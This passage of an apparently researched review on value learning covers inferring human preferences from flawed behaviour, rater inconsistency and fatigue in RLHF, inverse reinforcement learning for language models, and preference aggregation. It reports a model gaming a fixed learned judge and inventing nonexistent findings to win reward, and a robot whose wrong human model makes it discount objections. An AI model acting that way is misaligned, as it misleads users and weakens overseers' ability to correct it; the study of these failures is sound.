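Eight people judged ten such journeys, six of them inefficient or failed. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new method's and 0.51 with a Boltzmann model's, partly because a Boltzmann model treats retracing one's steps as fairly ordinary noise, whereas people see it as a sign that the walker has changed plans. Given three quarters of each attempt by five human players, the new method ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a word-building task.

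The method chose from a list of three goals in the maze and five in the word task, which is much simpler than working out how someone weighs a laptop against a detour. Its agreement with human judges shows only that it shares their assumptions about how people fail, which are probably good ones for a maze. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests using the same general idea, that people make sensible use of limited thinking resources, to narrow the range of planners. But the tired person at the controls may have planned well, and a limit on planning would not determine whether their effort should count.

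### Interfering with the person, or looking inside

An observer who can change the situation may learn more than one who only watches. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly picks from several options and learns how often each wins. Suppose an option wins half the time, but the user mistakes one loss in five for a win. This user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option wins 60% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices, and doesn't know how often each option really wins, cannot tell the two users apart, however long they watch.

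The observer can then make the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on it. A user with confirmation bias, who discounts bad news about options they already trust, will probably keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures distinguishes the two kinds of user if the user is confident enough at the start. The test doesn't work for every bias. Someone who misses some successes but recognises every failure will respond to a run of failures just as an unbiased user would.

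The test reveals a bias only because the researchers had already specified that both users in this proof want payouts. Otherwise, a person who keeps choosing a failing option might simply like it.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking at how a person reaches a decision as well as what they do. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if he holds two particular cards. She might want to win his money, or she might be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. She matches his bet. If she wants money, she has probably worked out from the cards that he is unlikely to win. If she wants to lose, she has judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her move is the same in both cases, but her reasoning would reveal her motive.

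Philosophers have long disagreed about which facts an interpreter may use. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that Donald Davidson tried to derive a person's beliefs and desires from their behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about them. Lewis's approach would, in principle, give a robot more evidence. But to read Alice's motive from her brain, the robot would need to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner. Brain activity has no labels like the variable names in a computer program, which might suggest the answer but could also mislead. For the tired person, even a perfect brain scan might show that fatigue amplifies the feeling of distance without showing whether the amplified feeling should count.

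### Stating the assumptions openly

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that nobody can know what other people want. Since their theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The paper calls these normative assumptions, and they include assumptions about which reward functions are plausible for a person or what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

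Every method in this field makes some assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Structural econometrics, the branch of economics that Rawat and Rust compare with IRL, assumes that people maximise expected rewards given their beliefs. IRL usually makes the same assumption but adds Boltzmann noise to people's choices. Weaker assumptions let a method infer less about what a person wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes only that a person's average regret shrinks towards zero as they learn. In general, this reveals their preferred action in each state but not how they rank the others, so a robot would learn that they avoid a laptop but not how long a detour they would accept to do so.

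Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, hopes that a few labelled examples might be enough. People could tell an algorithm that a particular error is a bias, or that humans are at least weakly rational. The algorithm might then learn to use psychology papers, novels and encyclopedias as evidence about what people want. Without those examples, it would have no basis for treating a psychology paper's claims as true, because the paper would be just more human behaviour.

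In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If a person wants the same thing in both cases, any difference must come from bias. A tired operator might carry the cup over the laptop and then, watching a recording, say that the robot should have gone around. This would be useful evidence that the shortcut was a lapse. However, the comparison would miss any bias that affects both the action and the judgement, and it works only if the person wants the same thing when operating the robot as when watching the recording.

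Armstrong also describes a pessimistic scenario, in which wants and biases are too mixed together for a few labelled examples to separate. He points out that some biases closely resemble tastes, and that moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. An algorithm could then learn all the labelled examples and still misclassify new cases. Making the algorithm more intelligent would not help if the categories themselves were unclear.

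Fatigue is a likely example of this problem. Armstrong notes that a wish to eat when hungry could be a temporary want that comes and goes with hunger, or a permanent want to eat whenever one is hungry. A tired person's wish for a shorter path is ambiguous in the same way. An engineer might label the demonstrated paths over the laptop as errors caused by tiredness, and the robot would then go around the laptop, as the rested person would prefer. But if the algorithm generalised from this label to every want that depends on the state of the body, it would also treat a hungry person's wish for lunch as a mistake.

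## From robot tasks to human values

An AI system that answers questions or runs errands online has much the same problem as the robot with the cup. It has to work out what people want from what they do, write and choose, and people make mistakes in all three. Value learning means having an AI system learn what people want instead of giving it a fixed, hand-written objective. Developers already train language models with close relatives of behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning, so much of the robotics research carries over. But a language model, unlike a robot arm, has been trained on a great deal of text about human error, and in some fields a computer can check the model's work without any reference to human behaviour.

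### What someone wants now and what they want overall

Christiano distinguished two kinds of value learning in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. Narrow value learning means learning what someone wants in a given task, for instance that they are trying to make an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. The system may correct what the person would recognise as errors, but it does not pursue short-term goals very different from theirs. Ambitious value learning means learning what someone wants overall, well enough that the system could keep pursuing their goals after they die. The easy goal inference problem is the ambitious version with unlimited data and computing power.

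Estimating w, the penalty for carrying a cup over the laptop, is narrow value learning. An ambitious learner would also have to work out how much the operator's wish to go home early should matter compared with everything else in their life. Christiano points out that people give inconsistent answers to such questions, and he doubts that a unified notion of "what I want" exists in many of these cases. The learner would also have to extend the answers to technologies and creatures that nobody has encountered yet.

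Narrow learning looks more practical, but it may not be enough for machines whose plans are much better than any a person could make. Christiano thinks it could achieve more than it appears to. People have some clear intermediate goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems, and a machine could use all its ingenuity to pursue these without resolving deeper disagreements. It could also help people deliberate by removing errors that conflict with what they are trying to do at the time. People with capable assistants might also form better long-term plans themselves.

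This defence still requires the machine to learn what "control" means and to recognise errors. The example of the tired operator shows that errors can be hard to recognise even in a task with two routes and one laptop.

### Machines that stay uncertain

Stuart Russell, who wrote the 2000 paper on IRL with Ng, proposed a general design in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. Cooperative IRL formulates this design as a game.

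Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to ask questions and accept correction. Suppose it thinks w is equally likely to be 1, 5 or 9. The average is 5, so by default it goes around the laptop. If it can ask first and get a reliable answer, it has a one in three chance of learning that w is 1, which would make the short route better by 2. Asking is therefore worth about 0.67 units of travel, and the robot should ask if the burden of asking is smaller than that. Likewise, it should let someone stop it, because that person may know something it does not.

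A wrong model of the person can remove this benefit. If the tired operator makes ten trips, seven of them over the laptop, a robot that assumes the operator is rested favours w = 1 over w = 5 by about 3,000 to 1. It plans to go over the laptop, and it now values the same question at only about 0.0007 units of travel. If someone objects, the robot treats the objection as one more noisy choice, which lowers the odds only to about 400 to 1. It would take five objections to change its plan.

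A machine built to Russell's design could therefore become confidently wrong in the same way as any other IRL system. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that Russell acknowledged the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour, as well as the problems posed by preferences that change or harm others and by conflicts between people.

### How language models learn from people

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests, and training raises the probability the model gives to each token of those answers. This is behavioural cloning with the log loss. When the model is in use, it continues from its own words instead of the demonstrator's, and *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) identifies this mismatch as one of the method's weaknesses.

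One advantage of text over robot data is that the record of a conversation contains every word either side wrote, whereas a camera does not record the force of a grip. But a written answer usually omits the thinking behind it, so a model trained on it can face the same difficulty as the robot whose operator already knew where the block was.

Developers also ask people which of two answers is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r. The usual formula comes from the Boltzmann model with two options, A and B:

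P(A) = exp(βr_A) / [exp(βr_A) + exp(βr_B)].

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βr_A) gives

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B))].

With β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Training minimises −log P for the answer the rater chose, the same loss that T-REX applies to pairs of demonstrations. If raters choose A 88% of the time, the fitted difference in reward is about 2, as it was for the two routes around the table. The comparisons determine only differences in reward, so adding the same number to every answer's score for a given request doesn't change the loss.

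Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty of strength λ for departing from the model it started as. The ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/λ).

If all raters choose less reliably, so that β falls to 0.25, every fitted difference shrinks to a quarter of its size. This has the same effect as making λ four times larger. The model changes less than it should but in the right direction, so this unreliability is less dangerous than errors that many raters share.

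### Inconsistent, rushed and tired raters

People often contradict their own earlier preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Someone who independently picked the better answer with probability 0.8 in each session would be equally consistent, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The 0.8 estimate slightly exaggerates the noise, because participants could also rate the answers "about the same" the second time. Agreement was 74% when the original preference was strong and 59% when it was slight, a pattern the Boltzmann model predicts.

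Other inconsistencies fit the model less well. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two public collections of ratings on roughly 100-point scales. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure just described.) When the same person had rated two very similar items, they counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. About 20% of these pairs in one collection and 36% in the other were inconsistent. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the highest possible harm score to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and a score of 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

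Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these ratings express no preference, because nobody has a considered view on a routine greeting. More importantly, the errors did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters scored content an average of 13 points less harmful than the other half did, and excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The consistent raters may also be wrong, since a person can be consistently too strict.

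The evidence on haste is mixed. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people checking AI-generated annotations, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, but a statistical model that included other variables associated more time with higher accuracy and more corrections. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had annotators compare 60 pairs of stories, and took their steady pace as a sign that nobody had started to rush. But annotators who hurry from the beginning can also keep a steady pace. The fastest one typically took 108 seconds for two stories of about 500 words each, which means reading more than 550 words a minute even if scoring took no time.

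The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue among the things that alter preference data and recommends periodic audits for raters whose standards drift. How much fatigue matters is still unclear. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, offer a calculation, though no measurements of actual raters. If a share f of the labels comes from people whose condition makes them more likely to choose A by an amount δ, the overall preference for A changes from p to

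p + fδ.

Collecting more labels does not reduce the shift. Suppose two answers are equally good, a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing A by 15 percentage points. Raters then choose A 53% of the time, and the reward model learns a difference of about 0.12. Reinforcement learning divides this difference by λ, so if λ is 0.1, the odds of producing A rather than B increase by a factor of about 3.3. If training reached its optimum, a model that used to give the two answers equally often would give A 77% of the time.

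Like the tired operator for whom distance feels twice as bad, a rater who finds reading tiring might favour a short answer that leaves out an important warning, and colleagues who work the same long shifts might do the same. Shared conditions also make the data look more reliable than it is. In another of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

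*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes estimating each rater's reliability during training, much as ILEED and IRLEED do for demonstrators. It reports better-aligned models, which is indirect evidence that unreliable raters make alignment worse. But like those methods, it will miss an error that every rater makes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether excluding inconsistent raters would improve a trained reward model, and nobody seems to have compared a model trained on labels from rested raters with one trained on labels from the same people when tired.

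### Inverse reinforcement learning for language models

Good answers are often easier to collect than reliable comparisons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys attempts to infer a reward from such answers. Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, trains one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it receives that answer alongside an expert's and either guesses which is the expert's or calls a tie. The critic earns a reward when it guesses correctly, and the policy earns one when the critic picks its answer instead, with partial rewards for ties.

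The underlying calculation closely follows maximum-entropy IRL. Ignoring a constant, the reward's parameters change in the direction

average gradient on expert answers − average gradient on the model's answers.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is the familiar difference between observed and predicted feature counts.

On a puzzle where four numbers must be combined to make 24, a small model reached 54.4% accuracy when trained with RARO, 40.7% when fine-tuned on the expert answers, and 57.7% when rewarded by a program that checked its answers. On general mathematics, a larger model reached 57.5% with RARO, 42.3% with fine-tuning and 66.2% with the checking program. It had scored 44.2% before training, so fine-tuning made it slightly worse. For poetry, which no program can check, GPT-5 preferred RARO's poems to the experts' 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the fine-tuned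 model's poems.

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, used a separate judge that can be larger than the model it trains. The judge is given one answer at a time, without the reasoning, and the model's reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the reference set. The table shows the success rates with the best judge for each task.

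| Source of training signal | Multiplying four-digit numbers | Arithmetic puzzle in code | Formula of a molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 0.5% | 45% | 95% |
| Program that checks answers | 94% | 86% | 68% |
| Learned judge | 95% | 88% | 82% |

Fine-tuning failed at multiplication because the reference answers contained only the product, without the working. The judge wasn't given any working either, but the model could try different ways of reasoning and keep those that led to convincing answers. Fine-tuning did better on molecular formulas, where written reasoning may matter less. The judge's small leads over the checking program on the other tasks do not show that it is a better source of reward, since Bou and colleagues trained the judge-rewarded models for longer.

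They also showed why the judge has to keep learning. When a fixed judge rewarded a model for writing plausible research abstracts, the reward kept rising, but 125 of the 128 final abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. When the judge trained alongside the model, the abstracts stayed varied and matched the biomedical subjects of the reference set, although nobody had described those subjects to the model.

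In the last experiment, the model received only the title of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health and had to write its abstract. Evaluators who had or were studying for a biomedical PhD saw the model's abstract next to the real one and tried to pick out the fake. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, compared with 44% before this training and 21% to 37% for three leading commercial models. But the model's abstracts described preliminary findings that did not exist. The judge rewarded the model for mentioning such findings because real abstracts do. The learned reward measured resemblance to good abstracts rather than quality itself.

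The same weakness would make flawed references a serious problem. If every reference product contained the same arithmetic mistake, the judge would learn to treat correct products as fakes, and the model would learn the mistake. Kim and colleagues used deliberately flawed demonstrators in their arithmetic experiment, but they had to state how far each could fall short.

Some researchers infer rewards in other forms. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a reward for the steps of an argument as well as for its conclusion. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have language models write the reward function as code that fits expert behaviour in simulated robots, grid worlds and phone apps. People can read the code, so in the cup example, an engineer who saw a crossing penalty of 2 could ask the laptop's owner whether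 that was right.

No developer seems to have published what share of a current model's training is based on human demonstrations or judgements. The share would depend on whether one counts the human writing that models learn from before fine-tuning. Ghafouri and colleagues think automatic checks and synthetic data may make human feedback less important, but maintain that it is still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Where a language model replaces the human judge, people still influence which answers it rates as good.

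### Whether a language model can tell a slip from an intention

A robot with data only on routes and their frequencies cannot infer that a tired person might regret a shortcut, but a language model has been trained on text about tired people, spilled coffee and regret. This may be the most important difference from the robotics problem, and it partly fulfils Armstrong's hope that an algorithm could use psychology papers and novels as evidence about what people want. It does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because those texts contain people's judgements about which behaviour counts as a mistake.

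A model that knows about errors in general may still fail to recognise them in a particular case. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The models read that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, and so on. Someone with no preference between the currencies would make the same choices to get the larger amount. Yet GPT-4o always concluded that people preferred Tenits, and both models then favoured Tenits in their own choices.

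This is the same error as inferring an exact value of w from someone who always goes around the laptop, when that behaviour only sets a limit on w. The prompt may have encouraged it by stating that people "tend to treat them differently". In another test, GPT-4o weighted losses 9% more than gains when given nothing to read, and 79% more after reading the abstract of a paper that reported this bias in people. But the researchers had told it to answer using only the abstract, so it may have been following instructions. Both models are also far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

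Robotics experiments point to other gaps. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), small language models guessed a simulated person's goal during a shared task. Their top guess was right 56% of the time, and on average they made their last wrong guess about 60% of the way through. *Act with Intent* (2026) uses a vision-language model to label what a robot is trying to do at each point in a demonstration. The paper acknowledges that the system has no way to represent an intent as wrong, and that it learned only from successful demonstrations.

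People's own explanations can supply what their actions leave out. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), researchers recorded people thinking aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The recordings contain 1,002 attempts that failed to achieve what the person intended and 136 slips, in which the input differed from what the person meant to do. A log of button presses would have mixed these together. It would still have offered a clue, because people corrected 134 of the slips, and an action that someone promptly undoes was probably a mistake. The tired operator's actions offer no such clue, because the operator never brings the cup back to take the longer route.

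Asking a language model what a person would want may give misleading answers. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people and five models chose their own goals in a learning task. People explored gradually and differed from one another, whereas most of the models either kept exploiting one solution or performed surprisingly badly. Copies of the same model also behaved much alike, so asking many copies would not have reproduced the variety among people.

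None of these experiments tests the case that matters most for the cup. A suitable experiment would collect demonstrations from people with known objectives, both when rested and when tired, and have a current language model infer the objectives from the tired demonstrations. The language model might well do better than a Boltzmann model with the wrong β, because it could account for fatigue even if no engineer had specified it.

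### Where a computer can check the answer

Christiano argued that a machine needs a model of human mistakes to do better than the people it learns from. In mathematics, it can use a proof checker instead. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of this conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. There was no human demonstration of such a proof to copy, and checking it required no model of mathematicians' mistakes.

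The rules of logic are the same for everyone, so a program can enforce them. To write a similar program for human values, someone must first decide what it should accept. A sensor could detect each time a robot carries a cup over a laptop, but not whether the laptop's owner would accept three extra units of travel to avoid it. Because AI improves faster at tasks that can be checked automatically, a system may become very good at carrying out an objective while identifying the right objective no more reliably than a tired human rater.

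### Whose behaviour counts

So far, the operator has mostly also been the laptop's owner. If someone else owns it, demonstrations reveal the operator's trade-off, but the owner loses the laptop. Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because a fairly small group of paid raters can influence answers that millions of people receive. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research finding that language datasets and models align more closely with Western, white, college-educated and younger people than with others.

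Adding more people does not settle how to combine their preferences. Suppose nine people have w = 2 and the laptop's owner, whose only copy of a thesis is on it, has w = 50. A reward model learns from their choices, and under the Boltzmann model the nine prefer the long route 27% of the time while the owner prefers it virtually always. The overall share is 34%, which fits w = 2.35, so the robot goes over the laptop. The owner's choice cannot count for more than one vote, however much they stand to lose. Averaging w would give 6.8 and send the robot around the laptop, but it assumes that one person's units can be compared with another's, and it rewards anyone who exaggerates.

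Another response is to learn a separate reward for each person or group. Ghafouri and colleagues object that this makes sense only if people have stable preferences and understand the question in the same way. One rater may read "helpful" as informative and another as comforting. In that case, developers need to clarify the question before adding a second reward model. Separate rewards also cannot help when one robot has to choose a single route for everybody in the room.

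### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, rejects the assumption behind most of these methods that an AI system is aligned if it satisfies one person's preferences or some combination of many people's. In their view, people form preferences from values and reasons that a single score may fail to capture, and they may have no settled way of trading some values against others. The paper proposes instead that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

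*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly construct their preferences by interacting with AI systems. A system that aims only to satisfy the preferences people express could therefore succeed by changing what they want. Ghafouri and colleagues' study gives some support to the idea that people construct their preferences, since many of its raters seem to have formed their views only when asked.

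A defender of preferences can reply that Russell used the word broadly, to cover whole futures, so preferences can include a wish to be fair, to keep a promise or not to be manipulated. On this account, the problem is thin evidence, such as hurried comparisons, and better evidence would correct it. This answers some of the objection, but it makes preferences much harder to infer, because no short list of features could represent them. It also does not help when a person has no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue more modestly that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably use, provided that the variation reflects real considerations and not the wording of the question.

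In the cup example, a standard such as "Do not carry drinks over other people's electronics without permission" protects the laptop without an estimate of w, however tired the operator is. It also gives the laptop's owner a say, even if they never touch the controls. But if the only other route takes ten minutes, or a wheelchair user is waiting for the cup, someone has to decide whether the standard allows an exception. A robot that had to predict that decision would again be inferring what people want from what they have said and done.
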